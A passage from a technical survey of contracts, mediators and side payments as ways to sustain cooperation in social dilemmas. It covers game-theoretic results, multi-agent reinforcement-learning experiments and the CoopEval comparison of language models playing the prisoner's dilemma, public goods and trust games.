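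The main example is a public good. Each of two players may contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and a second unit is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

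Suppose the two have made promises that lead both to contribute. The total is 4, so one of them, say Row, gets 2 or less. Row can do better by changing its promises in two ways:

- It promises to hand back whatever Column has promised to pay it, which restores the original game.
- It also promises to pay Column 1.5 if Column contributes and Row does not.

Not contributing is still dominant for Row. If Column contributes, Row now gets 2.5 by not contributing and 2 by contributing. If Column doesn't, Row gets 0 by not contributing and −1 by contributing. Column can work this out, so it contributes, which gets it −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. Row gets 2.5 and Column gets 0.5, so the total has fallen from 4 to 3.

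Row could get almost 3 by paying slightly more than 1, and Column could do the same to Row. Both players would therefore have to get about 3 each from mutual contribution to have no reason to change their promises, but there is only 4 to share.

This result depends on the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues overstate it when they cite it as showing that unilateral promises don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row would have to pay Column more than 1 to make it cooperate while Row defects. This would leave Row with less than 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay the other exactly 1 if it alone defects, neither can gain by changing its promises, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even under Jackson and Wilkie's rules. The equilibrium is fragile, because a player who defects alone also gets 2 after paying.

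Row's manoeuvre benefits Row whenever the combined payoff of a lone defector and a lone cooperator exceeds one player's payoff from mutual cooperation plus one player's payoff from mutual defection. In the public good example, the first sum is 3 and the second is 2 + 0 = 2. In the standard version, the second sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so the two are equal. Cooperation is therefore harder to reach by separate promises when the first contribution is worth more than the second, which seems fairly common.

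*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) reports that with three or more players, however, Jackson and Wilkie show that every efficient outcome is part of some equilibrium. Row's manoeuvre relied on handing back Column's payments. If Column has promised money to a third player instead, Row can compensate Column but can't take the money away from the third player. Yamada adds that the result assumes players can't refuse payments and puts no limit on what they can promise.

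Where separate promises fail to produce an efficient outcome, Jackson and Wilkie expect other institutions to appear, such as limits on the contracts people may write, agents who hold bonds, and binding adjudication by a third party.

### Unanimous acceptance and small steps

Yamada asks whether a right to refuse payments would solve the problem, and finds that this depends on what players can take into account when they refuse. If each player must decide which payments to accept in which outcomes without reacting to the other's promises, the right doesn't help in Jackson and Wilkie's public good game. Row refuses everything Column offers and promises to pay Column 1.5 if Row alone holds back. Column can't have ruled out accepting that payment, because the original arrangement kept Row from holding back by imposing a penalty in that outcome.

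This can be fixed by letting acceptance depend on the promises. Each player announces that it will accept only the agreed set of promises, and no payment takes effect unless everyone accepts. If Row now tries its manoeuvre, Column refuses, all payments lapse, neither contributes, and Row gets 0. Yamada proves that this can support any efficient outcome, with any division of the total that gives each player at least what it gets in some Nash equilibrium of the base game. If nobody may promise more than they earn in the game, the result still holds for divisions that leave no one with a negative payoff. In two-player games, it is enough that acceptance depends on the promises. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada (2005) finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes than two who make them simultaneously.

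Geffner and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which the players vote after all promises are in, and a single vote against cancels every promise. They illustrate it with this game:

| Row's choice | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

A is dominant for Column, so both play A and get 0, although they would get a total of 7 if both played B. A mediator can't get them to do that, because Column would get −3 and prefers 0. Payments can, but if Row alone decides on them, Column ends up worse off than without them. Suppose Row promises Column 2.1 if Row plays A and Column plays B, and 1.1 if both play B. B is then dominant for Column, which gets 0.1 instead of 0 if Row plays A, and −1.9 instead of −2 if Row plays B. Row plays B and gets 8.9, and Column gets −1.9. If the promise were put to a vote, Column would cancel it. Row would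 then have to offer at least 3 for both playing B, and an offer of 6 would give Row 4 and Column 3.

Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic in general, because it lets players nullify one another's binding contracts. This objection seems weaker where a platform records the agreements between agents, since requiring every signature before a contract takes effect works much like a veto. Geffner and colleagues propose an alternative without a veto, in which the players make promises in rounds. In each round, no player may add more than a small fixed amount for any outcome. After each round the players vote on whether to continue, and if anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

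In the example, the limit might be 1 per round. In each of six rounds, Row adds 1 to the payment it promises Column if both play B. The payoffs for that outcome move from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2 after the first round, and to 4 and 3 after the sixth. Then the players stop and play B. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both play A. Row can't force the bad deal, because with only one round's promise of 1, Column would still get −1 from playing B when Row plays A, instead of 0 from playing A.

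The general theorem is that if the base game has a *non-degenerate* Nash equilibrium, then for small enough steps there is a subgame perfect equilibrium that reaches the highest possible total payoff. The players can divide that total in any way that gives each strictly more than in the base-game equilibrium. Non-degenerate means roughly that every action a player doesn't use in the equilibrium would be strictly worse, and that the equilibrium conditions determine the probabilities of the actions the player does use. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, which prevents a player from destroying the equilibrium that serves as a threat with a single small promise.

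Geffner and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. In one of their games, two players get 5 each in an equilibrium where both have another action that does equally well. However small the steps, Row can break the tie by promising a tiny payment and burning a tiny amount of its own payoff. The only remaining equilibrium gives Row at least 9 and Column about 2. The highest possible total is 12, from an outcome that pays them 6 each.

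Smaller permitted steps require more rounds, so the process takes longer. Bad equilibria can also remain, although the players can't move far from the base game's equilibria if any of them can stop after the first round. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal division of the gain, to settle which of the many possible deals the players should aim for.

### When every equilibrium is optimal

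The results above show that good outcomes are possible. Christoffersen and colleagues prove the stronger result that every subgame perfect equilibrium yields the highest total payoff. Because they also tested their contracts on reinforcement-learning agents, they state the theorem for games that run over many steps, in which the agents' actions change a shared state.

One fixed agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all agents accept. The contract can make payments depend on the state and on everyone's actions, and can include a payment at signing. The theorem makes several assumptions:

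- Every agent sees the full state, and the contract can respond to all actions.
- Agents pay what they owe.
- The available contracts include every schedule of payments up to a large limit. If an agent can earn at most R in one step and discounts each later step by a factor γ, that limit is R/(1 − γ), the most it could earn over the whole game.

The proof starts from what the other agents would get if they refused the contract. None of them will accept less, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total payoff minus those amounts. If the set of available contracts is rich enough, the proposer can reach this bound with a contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan and settles the division with a payment at signing. The other agents are then indifferent between accepting and refusing. They cannot refuse in equilibrium, because the proposer could win them over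 by offering slightly more, and it would have no best offer, since a smaller increase would always work too. In every equilibrium, therefore, the agents accept and follow a plan with the highest total payoff.

This seems to contradict Tewolde and colleagues, who find that universal refusal is an equilibrium, but the results differ because of how the agents answer. The proof assumes that an agent accepts any deal that leaves it better off, which makes sense if its answer decides whether the deal goes ahead. That is the case if only one agent has to answer, or if the agents answer in turn and see the earlier answers. If several answer at the same time, each can refuse because it expects another to refuse. A designer can therefore get the stronger guarantee by collecting the signatures one after another.

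The assumption about actions is strong, since a contract may fail to cover everything that matters. Christoffersen and colleagues relax it for cases where the next state always shows who departed from the plan. The contract's terms can then depend on how the state changed instead of on the actions.

The theorem guarantees a high total payoff, but as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, only the proposer gains from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column would get 1 by refusing, so Row can propose the fine of 1.5 together with a payment of 1 from Column at signing. Row ends up with 3 and Column with 1. In the trust game, the proposer would get 16 and the other player 4. In the three-player public goods game, the proposer would get 2.5 and the others 1 each. All of these deals are individually rational, and the proposer gets the entire surplus in each.

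### Binding the moves as well as the payments

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) also starts from separate promises, but simpler ones. Each player promises to pay another if, and only if, that player follows a prescribed strategy. All payments are between players, as in a contract.

In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the lone cooperator gets 0. If Column defects on a cooperating Row, Column gains 0.4 and Row loses 0.6. Row is therefore willing to pay up to 0.6 to prevent this, and 0.4 is enough. If each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating, both cooperate and the payments cancel. A player can set the limit on its promise from its own possible loss, without knowing what the others would gain. Liu and colleagues show that, in games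 whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, such payments can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, and they give an efficient way to compute such an arrangement.

These arrangements are stable only in a weak sense. Liu and colleagues check whether a player can gain by changing its promise alone or its action alone, but a player might still gain by changing both. Suppose Row promises Column slightly more than 0.2 for cooperating and then defects. Column's best reply is still to cooperate, because the payment beats the 0.2 from mutual defection. Row gets just under 0.8 instead of 0.6. This is Jackson and Wilkie's problem again, since Row pays to keep Column cooperating while Row free-rides.

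They solve this with a mediator that combines the payments and the prescribed strategies into one binding offer. Each player must accept or decline the whole offer, so it can no longer pay others to cooperate while defecting itself. Such an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the full two-stage game, and it exists in every finite game for any outcome whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The condition on the total ensures there is enough to leave each player no worse off than in that worst equilibrium.

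When a mediator controls the players' moves, the payments no longer have to deter anyone. In the trust game, a contract has to threaten the trustee with a loss of more than 10, whereas a mediator that also controls the moves needs no payment. In Geffner and colleagues' game with the total of 7, the mediator has to transfer at least 3 from Row to Column. The drawbacks are that the players must trust a third party with both their moves and their money, and that accepting the offer is a Nash equilibrium but not, in general, a dominant choice.

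## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

The proofs above assume players who can work out the consequences of an offer before responding to it. A reinforcement-learning agent can't do that at the start. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward than it predicted. When several such agents share an environment, the reward for an action also depends on the others' behavior, which changes as they learn. A contract or mediator with a good equilibrium may therefore fail because the agents never find that equilibrium.

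The first studies to test contracts and mediators with reinforcement-learning agents date mostly from 2021 to 2024 and used small neural networks trained on simple games. These agents differ greatly from today's language models, but they start with no knowledge of game theory and no training on human text. If they learn to use a contract or a mediator, it is probably because of the incentives.

### Why independent learners defect

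In *independent learning*, each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column currently cooperates with probability q, Row earns 2q on average by cooperating and 1 + 2q by defecting. Row therefore learns to defect whatever q is, and so does Column. As both learn, q falls towards zero and both earn less, but neither can trace the loss to its own defection, because each agent's defection lowers only the other's reward.

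In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained two agents on a harsher version of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each agent 2, mutual defection pays each 0, and if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets −5. After training, the agents cooperated with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001.

Researchers often avoid this result by training every agent on the group's total reward, or by giving all the agents one shared neural network, so that an agent that learns to exploit the others also learns to exploit itself. Ivanov and colleagues use neither method, because both build in cooperation. They point out that the maker of self-driving cars can choose the cars' rewards but not those of the people who use them.

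### Contracts that agents practise before negotiating

Christoffersen and colleagues, whose optimality theorem for contracts appeared in the previous section, also tested contracts on learning agents. As in the theorem, one agent proposes a contract before the game and the others can veto it. Any transfers they agree on become part of their rewards for the rest of the game. Proposing and accepting contracts are just extra moves for the agents to learn, so any standard learning algorithm can handle them.

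They used five environments. Two are single-move games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The other three take many steps:

- In a common-pool game, agents pick apples that grow back faster where more apples remain, so greedy picking ruins the orchard.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody stops picking them and cleans a polluted river.
- In a traffic game, cars at a merge hold up an ambulance.

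In each environment, the researchers fixed in advance what would trigger a payment, and the agents negotiated only the amount. In Cleanup, for example, they negotiated how much the others would pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Ivanov and colleagues call the fixed conditions the main limitation of the experiments, and describe learning both the conditions and the amounts as an open problem. The limitation is considerable because, in a messy environment, the hard part of writing a contract may be working out which behaviour deserves payment.

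Even so, plain learning struggled with the enlarged game, because agents could not easily learn which contracts were useful. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have learned to defect, and Row proposes the fine of 1.5 that makes cooperation dominant. Column accepts, but both keep defecting out of habit. The two fines cancel, and each agent gets 1, the same as without a contract. The agents would have to play under the contract long enough to change their behaviour before they saw its benefit, and until then they have no reason to keep signing it.

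Christoffersen and colleagues call their solution Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. It separates the two things the agents have to learn:

1. The trainer draws a contract at random from the allowed range and puts it into force without asking the agents. They play under it and learn from the result. Each agent receives the contract as an input, so over many draws it learns how to play under any contract in the range.
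2. The trainer freezes what the agents have learned about playing. The agents then learn only to negotiate, which means which contract to propose and which to accept. An offer now leads at once to the behaviour it will really produce, so the rewards at this stage reflect what the contract is worth.

The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to act well under many weightings of several goals. Here each contract gives the agent a different reward, much as a different weighting would.

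Christoffersen and colleagues report that self-interested agents with contracts learned behaviour that is good for the group, while agents without contracts did not. They plot welfare as curves and give no table of values, so their gains are hard to compare with the normalised payoffs in the mediator experiments below. The first step of MOCA also has a drawback outside the laboratory, because agents with different owners would have to practise together under contracts that none of them had signed.

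*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, adds the theoretical result that a richer set of available contracts leads to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the environment. A richer set also gives learners more contracts to try, so Haupt and colleagues describe the choice of the set as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A set large enough to include an excellent contract may be too large for the agents to search.

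### A mediator that learns its own rule

The mediators discussed so far follow hand-written rules. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained the mediator alongside the agents. The mediator can behave differently for each possible set of delegators, and its reward is the sum of the delegators' rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this simple goal is enough to produce cooperation. The agents delegated 96% and 97% of the time. The mediator cooperated with a probability of 0.98 when both had delegated and about 0.01 when only one had. It learned this rule, the same one as in the first mediator example, because defecting gets the most for a lone delegator and cooperating gets the most for both agents when both delegate.

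With three agents, the same goal of maximising the delegators' total fails to get everyone to delegate. In the one-shot public goods game that Ivanov and colleagues used, a player who contributes gives up 1 unit, and the pool doubles before the three players share it equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The mediator will therefore contribute for any two delegators, since each gains 1/3 instead of 0. This is the lenient rule from earlier, and it lets the third agent gain more by staying out. Consistent with this, about two thirds of the trained agents delegated on average.

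Ivanov and colleagues call this mediator *naive*, and compare it with a *constrained* one that must also satisfy two conditions:

- **Incentive compatibility.** An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- **Encouragement.** An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating.

To make delegating worthwhile for each agent, the training procedure changes the mediator's training objective. When the mediator chooses a move for an agent, its objective is the delegators' total reward, plus a weight times that agent's own reward, minus another weight times the rewards of the agents that stayed out. During training, a second network estimates what each agent would earn inside and outside the group of delegators. The weight on an agent's own reward grows if it would do better by leaving, and the weight against outsiders grows if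 an outsider is doing better than it would by joining. These estimates require access to all the agents' observations and rewards during training, but not afterwards.

In the three-agent game, we can work out the best constrained mediator by hand. When only two agents delegate, it should contribute for them with probability 0.75. The outsider then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining, so it gains nothing by free-riding. The two delegators expect 0.25 each, instead of the zero they would get under the strict rule described earlier, which never contributes for two. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.774.

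The table gives payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The ten-turn game appears twice because Ivanov and colleagues varied how long a decision to delegate lasts.

| Public goods game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot, 3 agents | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| One shot, 10 agents | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
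| One shot, 25 agents | 0.0 | 0.014 | 0.817 |
| Ten turns, 3 agents, delegating one turn at a time | 0.019 | 0.145 | 0.478 |
| Ten turns, 3 agents, delegating for the whole game | 0.017 | 0.963 | 0.986 |

The naive mediator does much worse with ten agents than with three, and the payoffs may explain why. With ten agents and a growth factor of 2, each contributed unit returns only 0.2 to each player, so delegators gain from contributing only if at least six agents delegate. With exactly six, each delegator would gain 0.2, while each of the four outsiders would gain 1.2. Few agents learned to delegate (16%), and the mediator almost never contributed.

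### How long delegation lasts

In the ten-turn game, each agent starts with 1 unit and chooses each turn whether to contribute half of what it has. If all three always contribute, each agent's holding grows by 50% a turn and reaches about 58. If one agent never contributes while the others always do, that agent ends with about 16 and the others with about 5. An agent that must decide once for all ten turns should therefore delegate, even to the naive mediator.

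An agent that decides turn by turn ends a turn with 1.67 for each unit it held if it skips that turn, and 1.5 if it joins. Skipping lowers its payoff later, because the pools are smaller. The constrained mediator raised the normalised payoff under turn-by-turn delegation to only 0.478. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that using the same weights in all situations may have been too simple, or that mediators are limited when agents delegate to them for only one turn at a time.

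A two-step prisoner's dilemma isolates the effect of longer delegation. Mutual cooperation gives one agent −1 and the other 4 in the first step, then gives both 2 in the second. Mutual defection gives both 0 in each step. When agents could delegate to the mediator for only one step at a time, the disadvantaged agent delegated in the first step with probability 0.013. When one decision covered both steps, it delegated with probability 0.991, because cooperating in both steps earns it −1 + 2 = 1 instead of 0. Longer delegation lets a mediator make up for an agent's loss in one step with a gain in another, which a contract could do directly with a payment.

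The same difference between the devices appears in a one-shot game that Ivanov and colleagues call the prisoner's dilemma with sacrifice. It has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the second player can sacrifice itself, which gives the first player 5 and the second player nothing. The naive mediator learned to choose the sacrifice when both players delegated, because it gives the highest total payoff, 5. The second player then almost never delegated. The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both players delegated at least 98% of the time. Their total payoff was about 4.35, and the most any mediator could achieve is 4.5.

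The players could do better with payments. If the first player pays the second 2 for the sacrifice, they end up with 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Ivanov and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their payoffs. It is an example of something payments can do that a mediator can't.

### The Pareto mediator

McAleer and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the reward lost through punishment. With their Pareto mediator, each agent submits the move it would make on its own and chooses whether to delegate. If fewer than two agents delegate, all agents play the moves they submitted. Otherwise, the mediator looks for new moves for the delegators that raise their total reward and leave none of them worse off than they would be with their submitted moves.

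In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit "defect" and delegate to the mediator. Their submitted moves would give them 1 each, but mutual cooperation would give them 2 each, so the mediator switches both moves to "cooperate". If only one player delegates, the mediator plays the move that player submitted. Delegating to this mediator is therefore weakly dominant in any two-player game.

McAleer and colleagues compared it with a *punishing mediator*, which maximises the total reward if everyone delegates and otherwise uses the delegators to push the other agents' rewards as low as possible. This is harsher than Tewolde and colleagues' rule, which returns to the equilibrium of the base game. In Cleanup, two learning agents chose at the start of each episode whether to delegate the rest of it. If both did, either mediator played a pre-trained cooperative policy. If only one did, the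 punishing mediator played a policy trained to minimise the other agent's reward.

The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator 100% of the time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two agents' rewards were much higher than without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. With it, the average reward was about the same as with no mediator, and the worse-off agent earned much less. Early in training, when one agent tried delegating, the other usually had not, so the delegating agent spent the episode punishing its partner and earned little itself.

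This problem grows quickly with the number of agents, because they rarely all try delegating at once, and when only some do, they learn that delegating lowers their payoff. McAleer and colleagues also saw this pattern in games with random payoffs, where the punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator with two players and two actions each but fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew.

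The MOCA experiments ran into a similar obstacle. A contract brought no benefit until both agents had changed how they played, and agents that learn separately rarely change at the same time. Partly for this reason, Ivanov and colleagues train their mediator to do well for every group of delegators, including incomplete ones, so that delegating brings a small benefit before everyone has joined.

McAleer and colleagues note that with more than two players, staying out of the Pareto mediator can be the better choice. In the three-agent public goods game, for example, two delegators who submit "keep" would get 0 each. The Pareto mediator would raise this to 1/3 each by contributing for both, and the third agent would stay out and take 4/3. In this game, the Pareto mediator behaves just like the naive mediator. Some punishment seems necessary where outsiders can share in what the delegators produce,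 and the result of 0.75 above shows that the punishment can be mild.

Voluntary delegation also helps when the mediator may be wrong about what the agents want. McAleer and colleagues simulated diners booking tables at 300 restaurants, with tastes predicted from Yelp reviews. When the predictions were right, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everybody a table. When the researchers gave the diners strong preferences hidden from the platform, the planner sent many of them to restaurants they disliked. The Pareto mediator did much better because diners could book for themselves instead.

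### What the two lines of work can show

These experiments don't show whether contracts or mediators work better. Each study designed its agents for the device it tested, and none gave the same agents both devices in the same games. Both lines of research used Cleanup, but MOCA's agents had practised under random contracts, and McAleer and colleagues' mediator had a cooperative policy trained in advance. A difference in welfare could come from this training as easily as from the device.

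*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) compares a third approach with two baselines, a contract method and mediated reinforcement learning. In this approach, each agent announces its next move at every step, sees the other announcements, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the announced moves, and otherwise the agents choose freely. This works much like a mediator that acts only when everybody has delegated, except that the agents write the plan themselves.

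The agents also learn differently from independent learners, which see only that their proposals tend to fail. Each agent uses the other agents' decision rules, or its own estimate of them, to work out how changing its announcement would affect their willingness to commit. The study reports significantly higher returns than independent learning, the contract method and the mediator method. But these baselines don't model the other agents in this way, so part of the advantage may come from the learning method instead of the commitment device. The comparison was also designed to test the new approach, not whether contracts beat mediators.

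### What has followed

Later work on contracts has mostly changed who writes them. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a separate party, the principal, learns which payments to offer while an agent learns how to respond. The procedure provably converges to a subgame perfect equilibrium, and the principal doesn't need to see the agent's actions. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies a similar idea to Cleanup, where the principal recruits cleaners to work alongside the harvesters and searches for the contract terms and number of cleaners that give the highest welfare. Such a principal can search for a good contract so that the agents don't have to, but somebody then has to trust its goals, as with a mediator.

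*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weaker kind of mediator, which chooses the agent that leads at each stage but does not act on any agent's behalf. It considers the agents' past behaviour, so an agent that leads fairly can expect to lead again. When the mediator chose leaders by past behaviour alone, they learned to act fairly at every stage except the last, when they had no chance of leading again.

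*History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) uses money instead of signed contracts and studies agents that can hand tasks to one another. It starts with a two-step example. Agent A can first give up 0.1 to give agent B a reward of 1. B can then give A a reward of 9 without giving up anything itself. If B's choice can depend on what A did, there is an equilibrium in which both help, with expected rewards of 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If B can respond only to the current state of the environment, A has no reason to help, and B never gets more than 5.

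Remembering every past action is impractical in a long game, so Lu and colleagues give the agents a virtual currency. An agent's balance is a compact record of whether it has helped before, and it can't spend more than it has. Lu and colleagues argue that tracking balances and limiting transfers can encourage agents to collaborate in ways that earn them more from the task itself. As in a contract, the payments depend on what the agents do, but the currency has no value of its own. This could help where agents can't transfer their actual rewards, the difficulty Tewolde and colleagues raise about contracts.

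In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two language models negotiate for up to eight turns before they begin to move or trade. If they agree, another model turns the conversation into a structured contract, which both negotiators must accept before it binds them. The agents choose the conditions as well as the amounts, which the MOCA agents could not do. They also need no practice rounds to understand an offer, because they can read it. Tewolde and colleagues compare contracts with mediators, which these experiments do not, by giving the same language models both mechanisms in the same four games.

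## The CoopEval comparison of language models: design and overall results

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tests contracts and mediators along with two older ways of sustaining cooperation, repeated play and reputation, which need neither a binding agreement nor a third party.

### The models and what they are told

The study tests six model settings: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort; Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning; the May 2024 version of GPT-4o; and Qwen3-30B, a small model with downloadable weights. The models play the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, with the payoffs given earlier.

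The prompt describes a decision-making game without naming it, lists the points that each combination of actions yields, and tells the model to maximise its own total points. The actions have neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so that the model has to work from the payoffs instead of reciting a textbook answer. Even so, in one reasoning trace Gemini recognises "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the numbers alone.

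Each model gives a percentage for each action, for example 0% for A0 and 100% for A1, and a program then draws the action using those percentages. Tewolde and colleagues chose this format because language models are bad at randomising. All the models except Gemini without reasoning generate step-by-step reasoning before they answer.

Every combination of models, including a model against copies of itself, plays every game. Six models can fill the two seats of the prisoner's dilemma in 36 ways and the three seats of the public goods game in 216 ways. Each combination plays three times under each device, except under reputation, where partners change from round to round. The models make more than 50,000 decisions in total.

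### A run with a mediator

Suppose Claude and GPT-5.2 play the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator. The run has three steps:

1. **Propose.** Each model designs a mediator without seeing the other's design. The design is a short list that gives one action for each possible number of delegators, such as "defect if one player delegates, cooperate if two do".
2. **Vote.** Both models see both designs and approve or reject each one, and the design with the most approvals wins.
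3. **Play.** Both models see the winning rule. Each can now cooperate, defect or delegate, and can again spread its percentages over these options.

A mediator in this game has two entries with two possible actions each, so only four mediators exist, and only the one in the example above makes mutual cooperation stable. A model that understands the problem can therefore easily find the right design, and one good proposal is enough if the other player also approves it.

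### A run with a contract

A run with a contract has four steps:

1. **Propose.** Each model attaches a whole number to each action, positive for a reward that the other players pay and negative for a fine that they receive.
2. **Vote.** The models approve or reject each proposal, as they do with mediators.
3. **Sign.** Each model sees the winning contract and decides whether to sign. The contract takes effect only if all players sign.
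4. **Play.** If all have signed, the models choose their actions knowing that the payments will follow. Otherwise they play the base game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract that pays +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting has a payment difference of 2. This exceeds the 1 a player gains by defecting, so cooperating becomes the dominant strategy.

### What the procedures simplify

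CoopEval uses a counting mediator, which plays the same action for everyone who delegates. In the trust game, it can't distinguish whether a lone delegator is the investor or the trustee.

The contract is just as simple, with one payment per action, the same for every player, and no payment at signing. If everyone cooperates, the payments always cancel, so these contracts can't shift the gains from full cooperation towards one player, whereas the proposer in the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues takes the entire surplus. Agreement is probably easier here than it would be if the agents could bargain over how to divide the gains.

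The program also enforces both devices perfectly, making every mediator follow its rule and collecting every payment. The models can communicate only through their proposals and votes.

### Repetition and reputation

Under repetition, the same players meet again and see one another's recent moves, so a player who defects may lose its partners' cooperation later. Under reputation, each player is paired with a random partner each round and sees that partner's record, so a player who defects may lose the cooperation of strangers.

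After each round, there is an 80% chance of another, so four more rounds follow on average. A player who defects on a cooperating partner in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 immediately. If the partner then defects for good, the player loses 1 in each later round, or 4 on average. The trustee in the trust game faces the strongest temptation, a gain of 10, but loses 6 in each later round, or 24 on average. Rational players can therefore sustain cooperation when the games are repeated.

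The models see the three most recent rounds. Tewolde and colleagues run every game for 15 rounds and weight each round by the probability that the game would have lasted that long, which avoids the noise of runs that end early by chance.

Reputation comes in two versions. Reputation− shows the partner's own recent matches. Reputation+ also shows the earlier matches of the partner's former opponents, of their opponents, and so on. In theory, the extra information helps a player judge whether a partner that defected last round was cheating or punishing a cheat, since that depends on how the partner's opponent had behaved before.

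### The scores

The table gives the normalised payoff (0 if all defect, 1 if all cooperate), averaged over the four games, with the standard error across games. The last column shows the score after replicator dynamics, a simulation in which the more successful models become more common.

| Device | Average score | Standard error | Score after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
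| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.141 | 0.992 |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.138 | Not available |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.097 | Not available |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.082 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.037 | 0.999 |

Without a device, the models realise about 7% of the possible gain, and most of that comes from GPT-4o. It cooperates about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it keeps its unit about 80% of the time. The newer models nearly always defect, whether or not they reason first. This goes further than the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride more. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even the non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

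The differences between the devices are striking because, in theory, each can support full cooperation among rational players using simple strategies. The theorem about contracts and mediators also covers repetition and Reputation+, provided that another round is likely enough. So the scores measure how well these models find and follow a cooperative equilibrium.

Contracts lead mediators by 0.106, which is not much more than the standard error of the mediators' score. The comparison used only four games, and a different selection could have narrowed or reversed this lead. Contracts lead each form of reputation by about 0.5, a gap that is unlikely to be due to the choice of games.

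### Why selection helps cooperation with a device and harms it without one

The average scores assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, owners would switch to the models that earn more. Replicator dynamics simulates this switching over 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares for all models. At each step, a model's share grows or shrinks depending on how its payoff against the current population compares with the other models' payoffs.

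A simplified prisoner's dilemma explains why the results go in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a device, five sixths of the agents always defect and one sixth always cooperate. Against a random opponent, a defector earns 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3 = 1.33, while a cooperator earns 1/6 × 2 = 0.33. The cooperators disappear, so the defectors have nobody left to exploit and their payoff falls to 1. This is roughly what happens to GPT-4o and to the models that had profited from it.

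Now suppose a mediator cooperates only if both players delegate. Five sixths of the agents delegate and one sixth always defect. A delegator earns 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1.83, and a defector earns 1 against everyone. This time the defectors disappear, and the delegators' payoff rises to 2. Contracts have the same effect on a model that refuses to sign a good contract, because it gets only the payoff of mutual defection.

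Repetition also ends up close to full cooperation, which Tewolde and colleagues find especially impressive because repetition needs no binding commitment. However, the outcome of selection under repetition depends more on the population's starting mix. Suppose some agents cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good, and the rest always defect. With an 80% chance of another round, a cooperative agent averages 2 per round with its own kind and 0.8 with a defector. A defector averages 1.4 against a cooperative agent and 1 against its own kind. The cooperative agents do better only if they make up more than a quarter of the population, and below that share selection eliminates them. When a good mediator or contract is already in place, agents who use it do better however few they are, because they lose nothing when they meet someone who doesn't.

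The simulation changes only how common each model is. The models don't learn, since the payoffs come from matches already played. A score of 1.000 therefore means that the remaining models cooperate with one another. Scores for individual models can change a lot during selection. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but the second-lowest after selection. There is no selection result for reputation, because partners change within a run and the payoffs can't be broken down into fixed match-ups.

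### What reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the reasoning behind the decisions and mark which of 15 kinds of justification it contained, with more than one allowed. For mediators and contracts, the analysis covers only the last decision. The analysis also leaves out Gemini without reasoning, which gives no explanations.

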